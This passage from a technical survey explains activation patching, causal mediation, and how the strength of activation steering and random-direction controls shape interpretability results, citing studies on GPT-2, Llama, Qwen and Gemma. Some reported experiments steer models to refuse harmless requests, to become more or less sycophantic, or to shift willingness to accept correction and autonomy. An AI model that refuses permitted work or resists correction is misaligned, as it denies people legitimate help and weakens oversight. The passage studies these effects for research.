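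2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved clean value.

The researcher then measures how far the patch moved the output back towards the clean answer. With the margin defined as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", the normalised effect is

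(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the margin is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the margin, and 1 means it restored the clean margin. The effect can also be below 0 or above 1. The model's preferred answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris" only when the margin rises above 0, which here requires an effect above 0.25.

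Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that deal with the person, but not components that determine that the answer is a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. A component that shows no effect when patched may still be essential to the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using prompts that differ narrowly to explore what a component tracks, and prompts that vary everything in the hypothesis to confirm a whole circuit.

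They also recommend patching over zero and mean ablation in most situations, because it lets a researcher vary one feature of the prompt while holding the others fixed. Li and Janson agree that well-matched prompts reduce spoofing, but say such pairs may be difficult or impossible to construct for more general behaviours. On indirect object identification, where good pairs exist, optimal ablation ranked components much as patching did (a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation). Optimal ablation is therefore a reasonable substitute for patching when no suitable second prompt is available.

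### Necessity, sufficiency and the direction of the patch

A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call the usual clean-to-corrupted direction denoising. A component can pass one test and fail the other, because denoising tests whether restoring the component's clean value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while noising tests whether that value is necessary to keep the behaviour.

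Two small circuits show why. Components A and B each have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In the first circuit, the output is A AND B, so it is 1 only if both are 1. In the second, the output is A OR B, so it is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with clean A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
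| Corrupted, with clean B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with corrupted A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with corrupted B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, restoring A in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still 0, and the same is true in reverse. A researcher who only used denoising would miss both components. Corrupting either one in the clean run changes the output from 1 to 0, so noising finds both. In the OR circuit, restoring either component changes the output from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both. Corrupting just one has no effect because the other keeps the output at 1, so noising finds them only if the researcher corrupts A and B together. Real networks can have OR structures when several heads do the same job, or when a later head compensates for one that the researcher has removed.

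*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences for programs that search for circuits automatically, most of which use noising. Some of these programs test one connection at a time and leave it corrupted if the output hardly changes. In an OR circuit with inputs A and B, such a program corrupts A first and discards it because the output doesn't change. When the program then corrupts B, the output falls, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead, so the circuit it reports depends on the order of the search.

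Chen and colleagues also looked for these structures in GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and "adder" if both did, since inputs that add up have an effect under either test. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND, removing two did about as much damage as removing one, as expected if losing one input is enough to break the gate. For adders, removing two did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but this is weak evidence that the label is right, because a connection was labelled OR only if noising had missed it.

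Searching in both directions gave circuits whose removal harmed the model more than removing equally large circuits found by noising alone. The new circuits performed the task no better by themselves, and Chen and colleagues say their contribution is so far largely theoretical. A researcher who finds that a component has no effect in one direction should test the other before calling the component irrelevant.

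A late component can be sufficient in this sense without doing the whole computation, because its saved value already contains the results of everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. In the denoising test, restoring only the neuron's clean value restores the answer, even though the neuron could not have computed that value without the head.

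Researchers test whether a circuit can do the task alone by running the clean prompt and ablating everything outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that this is stricter than restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run, because the restored activations can affect the output through connections outside the circuit.

A component can also be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLPs from five language models for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. However, ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage, with a difference of only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points of accuracy, depending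 on the method used to find the circuits. The circuits for different tasks shared many components, mostly MLPs. These conclusions held with both zero and mean ablation. A researcher who relied on a necessity test alone could easily have mistaken general-purpose components for the mechanism of a particular task.

### How the corruption and the metric change the result

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of creating the corrupted run. Gaussian noising adds random numbers to the initial vectors of the key words, and token replacement swaps those words for similar ones, as in the Eiffel Tower example. Earlier work had used noise on GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, and found that the MLPs in the early-middle layers were especially important for recalling facts. Zhang and Nanda found the same peak in those layers with noise, but it was two to five times lower with token replacement.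 For some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

Zhang and Nanda's experiments on indirect object identification suggest a reason why token replacement and noise can give different results. GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, these heads placed 58 per cent of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement made them attend to the other name instead, as they should on the new prompt. Noise made them split their attention, with 26 per cent on one name and 21 per cent on the other, as if the mechanism itself had stopped working properly. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally direct the name movers, the normalised effect was 1.04 with token replacement and 0.49 with noise. They recommend token replacement where possible, because noise can put activations outside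 their normal range, but they call their evidence for this explanation tentative.

The choice of words to corrupt also affects the result. Replacing the second mention of the repeated name revealed at most one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the other two name positions, almost all the techniques found all three name movers.

The choice of metric can hide components that work against the right answer. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the model's preference for the correct name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, patching this head had to lower the correct name's probability by at least 0.027. But that probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so even a patch that reduced it to zero would barely have qualified. The head's measured effect was −0.022, so it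 went undetected. The logit difference has no such floor, and the same head showed up clearly when they used that metric.

Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference for exploration. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, and accuracy doesn't change until the top answer switches. But a patch that merely damages the model can also improve the logit difference. In the example with margins of 3 and −1, a patch that removed any preference between "Paris" and "Rome" would bring the margin to 0 and score 0.25, without restoring any knowledge about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately and comparing several metrics. They consider accuracy suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis, because the question is then whether the model gets the answer right.

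Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Miller and colleagues later examined more choices, including the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of the patch, and whether to edit whole components or single connections. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination. When they varied the method on published circuits, the scores for how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour often changed significantly, and they did not conclude that one combination is correct. In their view, the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform, so a score means little unless the researcher also states the method used to obtain it.

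### Causal mediation and interchange interventions

Activation patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed to work out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a new teaching method might raise exam results partly by making students study longer. The effect through study time is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. In activation patching, the cause is the change from the corrupted to the clean prompt, and the intermediate variable is the patched component.

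Let Y(x, m) be the output when the prompt is x and the component has the value it would take on prompt m, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The total effect of changing the prompt is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). We can split it in two ways:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)]

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] + [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket in each line is an indirect effect through the component. Denoising measures the one in the first line, and noising measures the one in the second. The two are equal if the component's contribution simply adds to everything else, but not if it depends on other components. For A in the AND circuit, the denoising effect is 0 and the noising effect is 1. In the OR circuit, these values are reversed. So how much of the behaviour goes through A depends on whether the researcher means the denoising or the noising effect.

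For the same reason, the effects of patching components separately need not add up to the effect of patching them together. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of three, five and ten neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL. The peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time.

A large indirect effect shows that a component carries some of the difference between two prompts, but not what the component represents. Interchange interventions use the same kind of swap to test a specific hypothesis about what it represents. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might describe the network and matches each of the algorithm's variables to an activation. The researcher can then use the algorithm to predict the exact output of every swap.

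Suppose a researcher thinks that one activation in a network that adds three numbers stores the sum of the first two. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and replaces that activation with its value from 4 + 5 + 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should compute 9 + 3 and answer 12. If the activation stores only the second number, the answer should be 1 + 5 + 3 = 9. If it stores the final total, the answer should be 15, and if the network ignores it, the answer should be 6. Ordinary patching would show only that the output changed, which fits the first three possibilities, so the researcher needs the exact answer to tell them apart.

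The usual score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. It is informative only if the predicted outputs differ between hypotheses for the chosen inputs. If the researcher swapped in the activation from 2 + 1 + 6, the output under the first hypothesis would still be 6, but it would also be 6 if the activation had no effect. Even a perfect score supports the hypothesis only for the kinds of input the researcher tested.

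### Choosing what to steer by mediation

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, tested whether mediation or probing is the better way to choose which attention heads to steer. They were interested in behaviours that spread over a whole response, such as writing in verse, where no single token shows whether steering worked. Their method, generative causal mediation, starts with pairs of prompts such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", along with the model's response to each. For every head, they run the original prompt, patch in the head's activation from the contrasting prompt, and compute

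log P(contrasting response) − log P(original response)

A high score means patching this one head makes the verse response relatively more likely, although the prompt is still a request for prose. They rank the heads by average score over 50 pairs and steer only the highest-ranked ones.

They compared this with three other ways of choosing heads. The first, called a knockout, used the same score but set the head to zero instead of patching it. The second trained a linear probe on each head and picked the heads whose probes were most accurate. The third picked heads at random. The experiments used three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters and covered three tasks: making a model refuse harmless requests, making it less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with the user's opinion) and making it write in verse. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the top score for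 the intended behaviour, for relevance and for fluency.

For each choice of heads, they tried three ways of steering: adding the mean activation difference between the two kinds of prompt, overwriting the head's activation with its mean on contrasting prompts, and using a small trained adapter called ReFT. The table shows success rates averaged over the models, the tasks, and 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads.

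| Steering method | Patching | Knockouts | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the mean difference | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Overwriting with the mean | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Trained adapter | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| All methods | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Heads chosen by patching did best with every steering method, but they clearly beat heads chosen by probes only when the researchers added the mean difference. Patching beat probes in 18 of the 27 combinations of model, task and steering method, tied in 3 and lost in 6. A fast approximation to patching, which multiplies the change in each activation by a gradient, performed as well on average and needs far less computation.

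Selecting heads by knockout scored slightly below random selection overall, although knockouts, like patching, are causal tests. Patching tests whether a head can move the response towards verse, which is close to what steering uses it for, whereas a knockout shows what happens when the head contributes nothing. A causal ranking may therefore be of little use for steering if it comes from an edit unlike the steering.

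Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used the same small set of prompts to choose the heads, build the steering vectors and measure the success rates in the table. On prompts from other datasets, the success rates were 10 to 30 per cent for sycophancy, 40 to 80 per cent for refusal and 20 to 80 per cent for verse, depending on the model. Selecting heads may also be unnecessary for these tasks. In Qwen, one of the three models, adding the mean difference to every head at the lowest strength succeeded on 94 to 100 per cent of the original prompts in all three tasks. The researchers acknowledge that steering all heads sometimes works equally well, and expect selection to matter more when controlling several concepts at once. Their results still support mediation over probes for finding a small set of heads to steer.

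### Whether steering needs a removal test

Steering adds the same vector to the activations for every input, so that h becomes h + αv. A change in behaviour shows that adding αv was sufficient to cause it under the tested conditions, but not that the network normally uses v to produce the behaviour. Steering is also a looser test of sufficiency than denoising, because denoising inserts a value that the network itself has produced, whereas a researcher can raise α until the activation is unlike any the network normally computes.

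Some researchers therefore argue that anyone who claims a network uses a probe's direction must also test what happens without it. If v has length 1, removing it means replacing h with

h − (vᵀh)v

Removing the component of h along v is the same as steering with α = −vᵀh, a strength that varies by input. As with amnesic probing, if the behaviour weakens after the removal, the network was relying on something that lies along v.

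An independent researcher's experiments give the argument some support. The researcher compared mean differences with logistic regression probes for refusal and sycophancy in several families of open models. Steering changed the behaviour in every case, but removal did not always do so. In Gemma-2, removing the mean difference for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it, while removing the probe's direction did lower it. For sycophancy in Llama-3, only removing the mean difference had the expected effect.

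The proposed explanation is that the mean difference can include a feature that merely accompanies the behaviour, such as a more formal style in one group of prompts. If this feature dominates, removing the direction mostly deletes that feature and leaves the relevant information in place. In Gemma-2, the researcher removed the largest source of variation within each group and recomputed the mean difference. Removing this corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 points.

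The researcher also proposed using the original direction when its cosine with the corrected one is at least 0.80, and the corrected direction otherwise. In 17 of 22 cases, there was a direction whose removal worked, and the rule picked one every time. The removal test flagged the other five cases. But the researcher had set the threshold using the same cases, so the rule still needs to be tested on other models and behaviours.

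Removing a direction v by projection sets the activation's coordinate along v to zero, so it can cause spoofing in the same way as zero ablation. If that coordinate is normally 9 or 11, setting it to its mean of 10 is a better test of whether the information matters. A null result from a removal test can't establish that the network makes no use of v, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere, as in the OR circuit, or later layers may compensate for the loss.

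Researchers who claim that a model uses a certain direction to decide whether to refuse should show that refusals fall when they remove that direction. They do not need this removal test if they only want to make the model refuse more often, because steering with the direction can work reliably even if the model never uses it on its own.

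## Setting the strength of a perturbation and measuring its side effects

Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to an activation, and the choice of α can change what the experiment appears to show. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, describes steering Llama-3.1-8B on simple sums along the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream. With a weak push, the model still adds the two numbers. With a stronger push it multiplies them, and with an even stronger one its output breaks down. A researcher who tried only one strength could conclude that the neuron has no effect, that it controls arithmetic, or that it only disrupts the output.

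To tell these cases apart, researchers test a range of strengths and plot the results as a dose-response curve. The curve is useful only if the strengths are in comparable units and they also measure the damage at each strength.

### Units of dose

The coefficient α is hard to interpret by itself, because the size of the perturbation also depends on the length of v, and its effect depends on the size of the activation it alters. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used steering to make two models less sycophantic. In Gemma, the effect was distinguishable from that of random directions at a coefficient of 1,000 and was largest at 2,000. Qwen responded more steeply to increases in the coefficient, and some of its conditions had already degraded at 500.

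A relative dose corrects for both lengths. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines it as

η = |α| ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of unsteered activations at the same layer. If activations have an average length of 100 and v has a length of 2, a coefficient of 16 gives a relative dose of 0.32.

Two perturbations with the same relative dose can have different effects if they point in different directions. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that sensitivity, measured by the change in the model's output distribution, differed by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. Some researchers therefore match doses by their effect on unrelated text (the off-target KL) instead of by length.

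### Activation plateaus

The dose-response curve is often almost flat at low doses. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the activations just after the first layer from their values on one prompt to their values on another. The output hardly changed within a stable region, then changed sharply at its boundary. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries sharpened with training and model size.

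Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how far a push must go before the model responds. They rotated an activation a towards a chosen direction by an angle φ, without changing its length:

a(φ) = cos φ · a + sin φ · ‖a‖ · u

Here u has length 1 and points along the part of the chosen direction that is perpendicular to a. The measured response was how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer. This response stays near zero for small angles, a range called the activation plateau. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which the response first exceeds a set threshold. Because of the plateau, a null result at a single low dose is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

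In six models, they also compared directions for concepts such as gender and wealth with mixtures of two such directions. A perturbation had to be larger along a mixture than along a pure direction to leave the plateau. They summarise this with an exponent that equals 2 if the model treats mixtures and pure directions alike. The exponent averaged 2.42 for concept directions in Gemma-2-9B and 2.03 for random ones. The difference is consistent but small in practice, since at an exponent of 2.42 the perturbation must be only about 6 per cent larger along an even mixture than along a pure direction.

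The result fits the theory that networks suppress small disturbances as noise but still respond to the features they compute with. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that the plateaus could instead reflect a more general robustness. In preliminary searches, they also found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Rising, saturating and reversing

Beyond the plateau, the target behaviour often rises along an S-shaped curve. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives this shape for the total probability of words related to the steered concept. The probability of a single word can rise and then fall as stronger steering boosts other words more. The model's error in predicting ordinary text is lowest near zero dose, grows in both directions, and eventually levels off.

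The levelling off comes from normalisation, the rescaling step that transformers apply to the residual stream before using it. This step removes the length of h + αv and keeps only its direction. As α grows, that direction approaches the direction of v regardless of h, so the model gives nearly the same output for every prompt. A plateau in a dose-response curve can therefore mean that the model's output no longer depends on its input.

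Increasing the strength of a perturbation may also weaken its intended effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 on a range of personality traits and writing styles. Expression of the trait usually peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then declined, while the coherence and relevance of the answers fell steadily. A few traits, mostly related to format and style, benefited from stronger steering.

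Even within one model the shape can differ between behaviours. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits of a model that acts as an agent:

- For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with dose until the output suddenly collapsed.
- For eagerness to use tools, moderate doses made performance worse, and higher ones produced a new and stable pattern of behaviour.
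- For persistence and risk calibration, steering made the model ask the user fewer questions without making it do anything else instead.

The accuracy of the probe behind each vector did not predict which pattern would appear. The paper also concludes that coherence depends on the direction of a perturbation as well as its size, because the model stayed coherent at a multiplier of 3 with the autonomy vector but collapsed at the same multiplier with the deference vector. This is weak evidence, because the deference vector was 2.7 times as long and the same multiplier therefore produced a larger perturbation.

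With curves like these, a single slope or a ratio of two effects can be misleading. Suppose steering raises a behaviour from 10 to 90 per cent in both a chatbot and an agent, but the agent always needs twice the dose to get the same effect. The chatbot's response may be ten times the agent's at a low dose, but the ratio falls to 1 at a high dose, where both are at 90 per cent. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) therefore compares the doses that produce the same effect, which always differ by a factor of two in this example.

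A saturating perturbation can produce a false null result. Researchers often swap answer labels between trials, so that "A" means "cooperate" in half of them and "defect" in the other half. If a strong perturbation makes the model answer "A" to every question, the model will cooperate in exactly half of the trials. If it already cooperated half the time, the average won't change, even though the perturbation determined every answer. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this artefact in steering experiments on games. Researchers can detect it by checking the raw letters as well as the decoded choices.

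### A different strength for each input

The best perturbation strength also varies from one input to the next. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese using the mean difference between its activations on Wikipedia texts in the two languages. They rotated individual activations along this direction and measured how quickly the output of the next few layers changed. English and Chinese activations lay in separate regions, called basins, where the output changed slowly, and it changed quickly at the boundary between them. If steering works by moving an activation from one basin to the other, a perturbation of fixed strength will fall short of the target basin for some tokens and overshoot it for others.

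To test this, they chose a strength for each token that would place it at the slowest-changing point of the neighbouring basin. The table shows how often the model's most probable next token was Chinese. They tuned the fixed strength on separate Wikipedia text. The last row uses the best strength for each token, found by trying different strengths.

| Choice of strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
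|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Set for each token by the basins | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Most of the improvement came from tuning the fixed strength. Using the basins added 1 point on Wikipedia and about 3 on other web text, and on Wikipedia the method was still 10 points short of the best possible choice. This supports the idea that basins matter for steering, but leaves much of the variation between tokens unexplained. The test also checked only the script of the next token, so it does not show whether the steered text made sense.

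### The control window of a single neuron

Liu's account of single-neuron steering tries to predict whether any dose will change a behaviour without wrecking the output. Each neuron in an MLP adds a multiple of a fixed vector v, its write vector, to the residual stream r. Liu adds a further dose t of the same vector, so that r becomes r + tv, and defines the neuron's budget as

B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

At a dose of B, the perturbation has the same norm as the residual stream. The ratio g = t/B is the relative dose in different notation.

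Because normalisation discards length, Liu describes the state of the model by the alignment between r + tv and v, which is the cosine of the angle between them. For most neurons r and v are nearly perpendicular before the push. The vectors r, tv and r + tv then form a right-angled triangle, and the alignment is

t‖v‖ / √(‖r‖² + t²‖v‖²) = g / √(1 + g²)

It starts at 0 and approaches 1 as the dose grows. Measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places, but this confirms only the geometry of the push, not yet any effect on behaviour.

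The trigger is the alignment at which the target behaviour appears, and the collapse ceiling is the alignment at which the output degenerates into repetition or scrambled text. If the trigger is lower than the ceiling, the doses between them form an open control window; otherwise the window is closed, because the output collapses before the behaviour can appear.

Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and the write vector has length 2, so that B = 50. A trigger of 0.3 corresponds to g = 0.3/√(1 − 0.3²) = 0.314, or a dose of about 15.7. If the output collapses at 1.5B, a dose of 75, the ceiling is 1.5/√(1 + 1.5²) = 0.83, well above the trigger, so the window is open. If it collapses at 0.31B, a dose of 15.5, the ceiling is 0.296, just below the trigger, so the window is closed.

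These two collapse points are close to what Liu measured in 24 random neurons from each of six models. The average collapse point ranged from 1.37B to 1.65B in the five Qwen and Llama models but was only 0.31B in Gemma-3-4B, so the same relative dose can be harmless in one model and destructive in another. Liu attributes Gemma's low collapse point to a single dimension that carries almost all the length of its residual stream. A push that is small compared with the whole stream can therefore still overwhelm the other dimensions, which do much of the computing.

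In two cases with clear right answers, the window is open because the trigger is well below the ceiling. The arithmetic neuron has a trigger between 0.3 and 0.4 and a ceiling of about 0.84. A neuron in Qwen3-4B that switches the output from English to Chinese has a trigger of 0.32 and a similar ceiling. It switched the language even when the prompt required English, while ten other neurons from its layer with similar budgets never did.

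The two neurons take effect at different speeds. Inside its window, the language neuron changes the first token. The arithmetic neuron changed nothing in the first six tokens at any of thirteen doses, and multiplication appeared only by the eighth. A researcher who checked only the next token would have concluded that the arithmetic neuron had no effect. Whether the switch to Chinese appears can also depend on how much text the researcher generates. At an alignment of 0.28 the switch was immediate, but at 0.20 it took 96 tokens.

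### How well the account predicts

Liu concedes that the rule is close to a definition, since coherent control means that the behaviour changes before the output collapses. The account has empirical content only if it can predict the thresholds. Liu predicted the ceilings of new neurons from their budgets and from collapse measurements in the same model family, but had no theory for the trigger. Nearly every prediction used a trigger of 0.45, although measured triggers ranged from 0.22 to 0.70.

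For each of fifteen held-out neurons in five models, Liu recorded a prediction of whether the window would be open or closed before testing any dose. Eleven predictions were right. Ten windows turned out to be open, so always guessing "open" would have scored ten, and one more correct prediction out of fifteen is no real evidence of predictive skill. Liu predicted "closed" only for the two Gemma neurons. Someone who knew that Gemma collapses easily and guessed "open" for every other model would have got twelve right.

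Liu treats the error in the predicted ceilings as the better test. It averaged 0.14 overall and about 0.07 outside the last fifth of the layers. But the ceilings from the worked example (0.83 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.296 for every Gemma neuron) also give an average error of 0.14 on the same data. The test therefore supports the claim that collapse comes at a roughly fixed multiple of the budget within a model family, but shows no gain from Liu's finer adjustments. All fifteen neurons related to refusal, and Liu also found that a model can stop refusing without giving a useful answer.

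The misses help explain null results. Two windows near the end of the network were closed because no coherent dose affected the behaviour, probably because too few layers remained to act on the push. The method of pushing can also matter. In Gemma, an extra normalisation step after the MLP limits each neuron's contribution, so raising the neuron's own activation never brought the alignment above 0.19. Adding the write vector directly to the residual stream could raise the alignment much further, but the output then collapsed.

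### Why gradient scores can miss a controller

Testing many doses on every neuron takes a lot of compute, so researchers often rank neurons by gradient first. The gradient is how fast a behaviour's margin changes under a very small push. Liu found that this ranking put real controllers near the bottom. The language neuron was in the lowest few per cent, although it switched the language on all 12 test prompts. The arithmetic neuron ranked last in a pool of 61.

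Ranking neurons by their gradient at zero dose can miss a neuron that controls the answer. Suppose the margin between the wanted and the unwanted answer is −4 without steering. Steering neuron P at dose t changes the margin to −4 + 0.02t², and steering neuron Q changes it to −4 + 0.1t. At t = 0 the gradient is 0 for P and 0.1 for Q, so the ranking favours Q. But P makes the margin positive at a dose of about 14, while Q needs a dose above 40. If the output collapses at a dose of 30 in both cases, only P can control the answer.

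Liu adds that a neuron with a long write vector tends to have a large gradient, because each unit of dose is a bigger push, but it also has a small budget, and the model collapses at a lower dose. Ranking by gradient therefore tends to favour neurons that break the model early. Ranking by curvature, the t² term, doesn't solve the problem, since a scan of 200 neurons by curvature picked out ones that had no effect when Liu tested them.

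These results cover only the next-token gradient, measured at zero dose, and a few neurons chosen because they were known to work, so they do not show that gradients are useless for finding controllers. The next-token gradient is a particularly poor guide to a neuron whose effect takes eight tokens to appear. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues instead scored attention heads with a gradient approximation based on whole responses, and the heads it selected worked as well for steering as those selected by patching.

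### Measuring the damage

Researchers need a definition of collapse before they can say at which dose it happens. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered features that make a model refuse more often, using coefficients from 0 to 20. It flagged an output as collapsed if any of these held:

- the output had fewer than five tokens
- one token appeared more than 15 times in a row
- the unsteered model gave the text an average log-probability below −5 per token

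The repetition test is necessary because repeated text is easy to predict, so a language model can assign a high log-probability to an endless loop. Liu measured repetition by the share of word pairs in an output that are distinct, but this measure wrongly flagged long, fluent answers as collapsed. It also needed a separate version for Chinese, because Chinese has no spaces between words.

*Look Before You Steer* left collapsed outputs out of the behaviour score. This keeps gibberish from counting as a change in behaviour, but it can also hide a failure. If 90 of 100 outputs collapse and 8 of the other 10 are refusals, the refusal rate is 80 per cent, even though the dose destroyed most of the outputs. The share of excluded outputs therefore belongs next to the score. For each feature, the study looked for the smallest coefficient that changed the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. It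 recorded features that never produced this change as needing a coefficient above 20, which avoids claiming that they have no effect at any dose.

Damage usually begins well before collapse. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracked answer length, the size of the change to the activations, and how natural the steered text was, as scored by the unsteered model. With two of its methods, the text scored as most natural near the best steering strength, so side effects do not always grow steadily with strength. These measures do not show whether the model can still answer questions correctly, which requires separate tests.

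### The behaviour-capability frontier

Raj looks for the strength that changes the behaviour most while keeping losses on other tasks below a limit. The largest change achievable at each limit forms what Raj calls the behaviour-capability frontier. Raj tests four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and willingness to accept correction. In each model, Raj steers each behaviour up and down with a mean difference, which gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

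Raj first built the directions from one set of examples and used a second set to choose the layer with the largest behavioural effect. At that layer, Raj tested four strengths for each direction on the capability benchmarks MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). A strength was acceptable if, on all three benchmarks, the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within a maximum allowed loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj picked the acceptable strength with the largest behavioural effect, or zero if none helped, and fixed every choice before testing on new questions.

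A frozen setting survived if the behavioural effect was still clearly above zero and all three benchmarks were still within the budget.

| Loss budget | Non-zero settings | Survived | Share of non-zero settings | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Across all the distinct non-zero settings, the average behavioural gain was almost the same on new examples (0.124) as on the examples used for selection (0.125). The gain is the change in the probability of one of two answers, so it doesn't measure how often the answer itself changed. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioural effect, but only 9 passed the capability test.

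Part of that failure rate is probably noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4 per cent of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.04/1500), or about 0.5 points, so the lower end of a 95 per cent interval is about 1 point below the estimate. A harmless setting would then fail a 1-point limit on any one benchmark about half the time, and it has to pass on all three. Testing against a limit this tight requires far more questions.

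Settings that met the 3-point budget on the three benchmarks still harmed other abilities. Accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average. The test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations, but the average loss was well above the 3 points allowed on the benchmarks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose by 6.6 per cent, and generally rose more at higher relative doses.

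In two of Llama 3.1's steering conditions, 7 and 5 of the 24 free-form answers were unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and Raj excluded them from the scores. Among the rest, steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering hallucination in either direction made it worse. Raj also chose the layer for its behavioural effect alone, so another layer might have given a frontier with a better trade-off.

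## Comparing a perturbation with random and shuffled ones

A dose-response curve shows what one direction does at each strength, but not whether another direction would have done the same. Suppose a model's margin for the true answer is −4 because the model tends to agree with a mistaken user. Any perturbation that makes the model favor one answer over another less strongly will move the margin closer to 0, and so seem to make the model more truthful. Researchers check for this by repeating the experiment with null directions, which are random or shuffled directions applied at the same strength. If steering raises the margin by 3 and the null directions raise it by 2.5 on average, most of the gain probably has little to do with truthfulness.

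Comparing a steering direction with a null direction can rule out only explanations based on properties the two share. A random vector of the same length shares only its length with the steering direction, so if the steering direction has a larger effect, that shows only that the size of the perturbation doesn't explain the effect. Stricter null directions share more properties with the steering direction, so they can rule out more explanations.

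### Four kinds of null direction

The simplest null is isotropic, with every direction equally likely. A researcher draws each coordinate from the same normal distribution and rescales the resulting vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), for example, uses five such vectors with the same length as its steering vector. In high dimensions, almost all isotropic vectors are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Their cosine with that direction has a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, or about 0.014 for d = 5,000.

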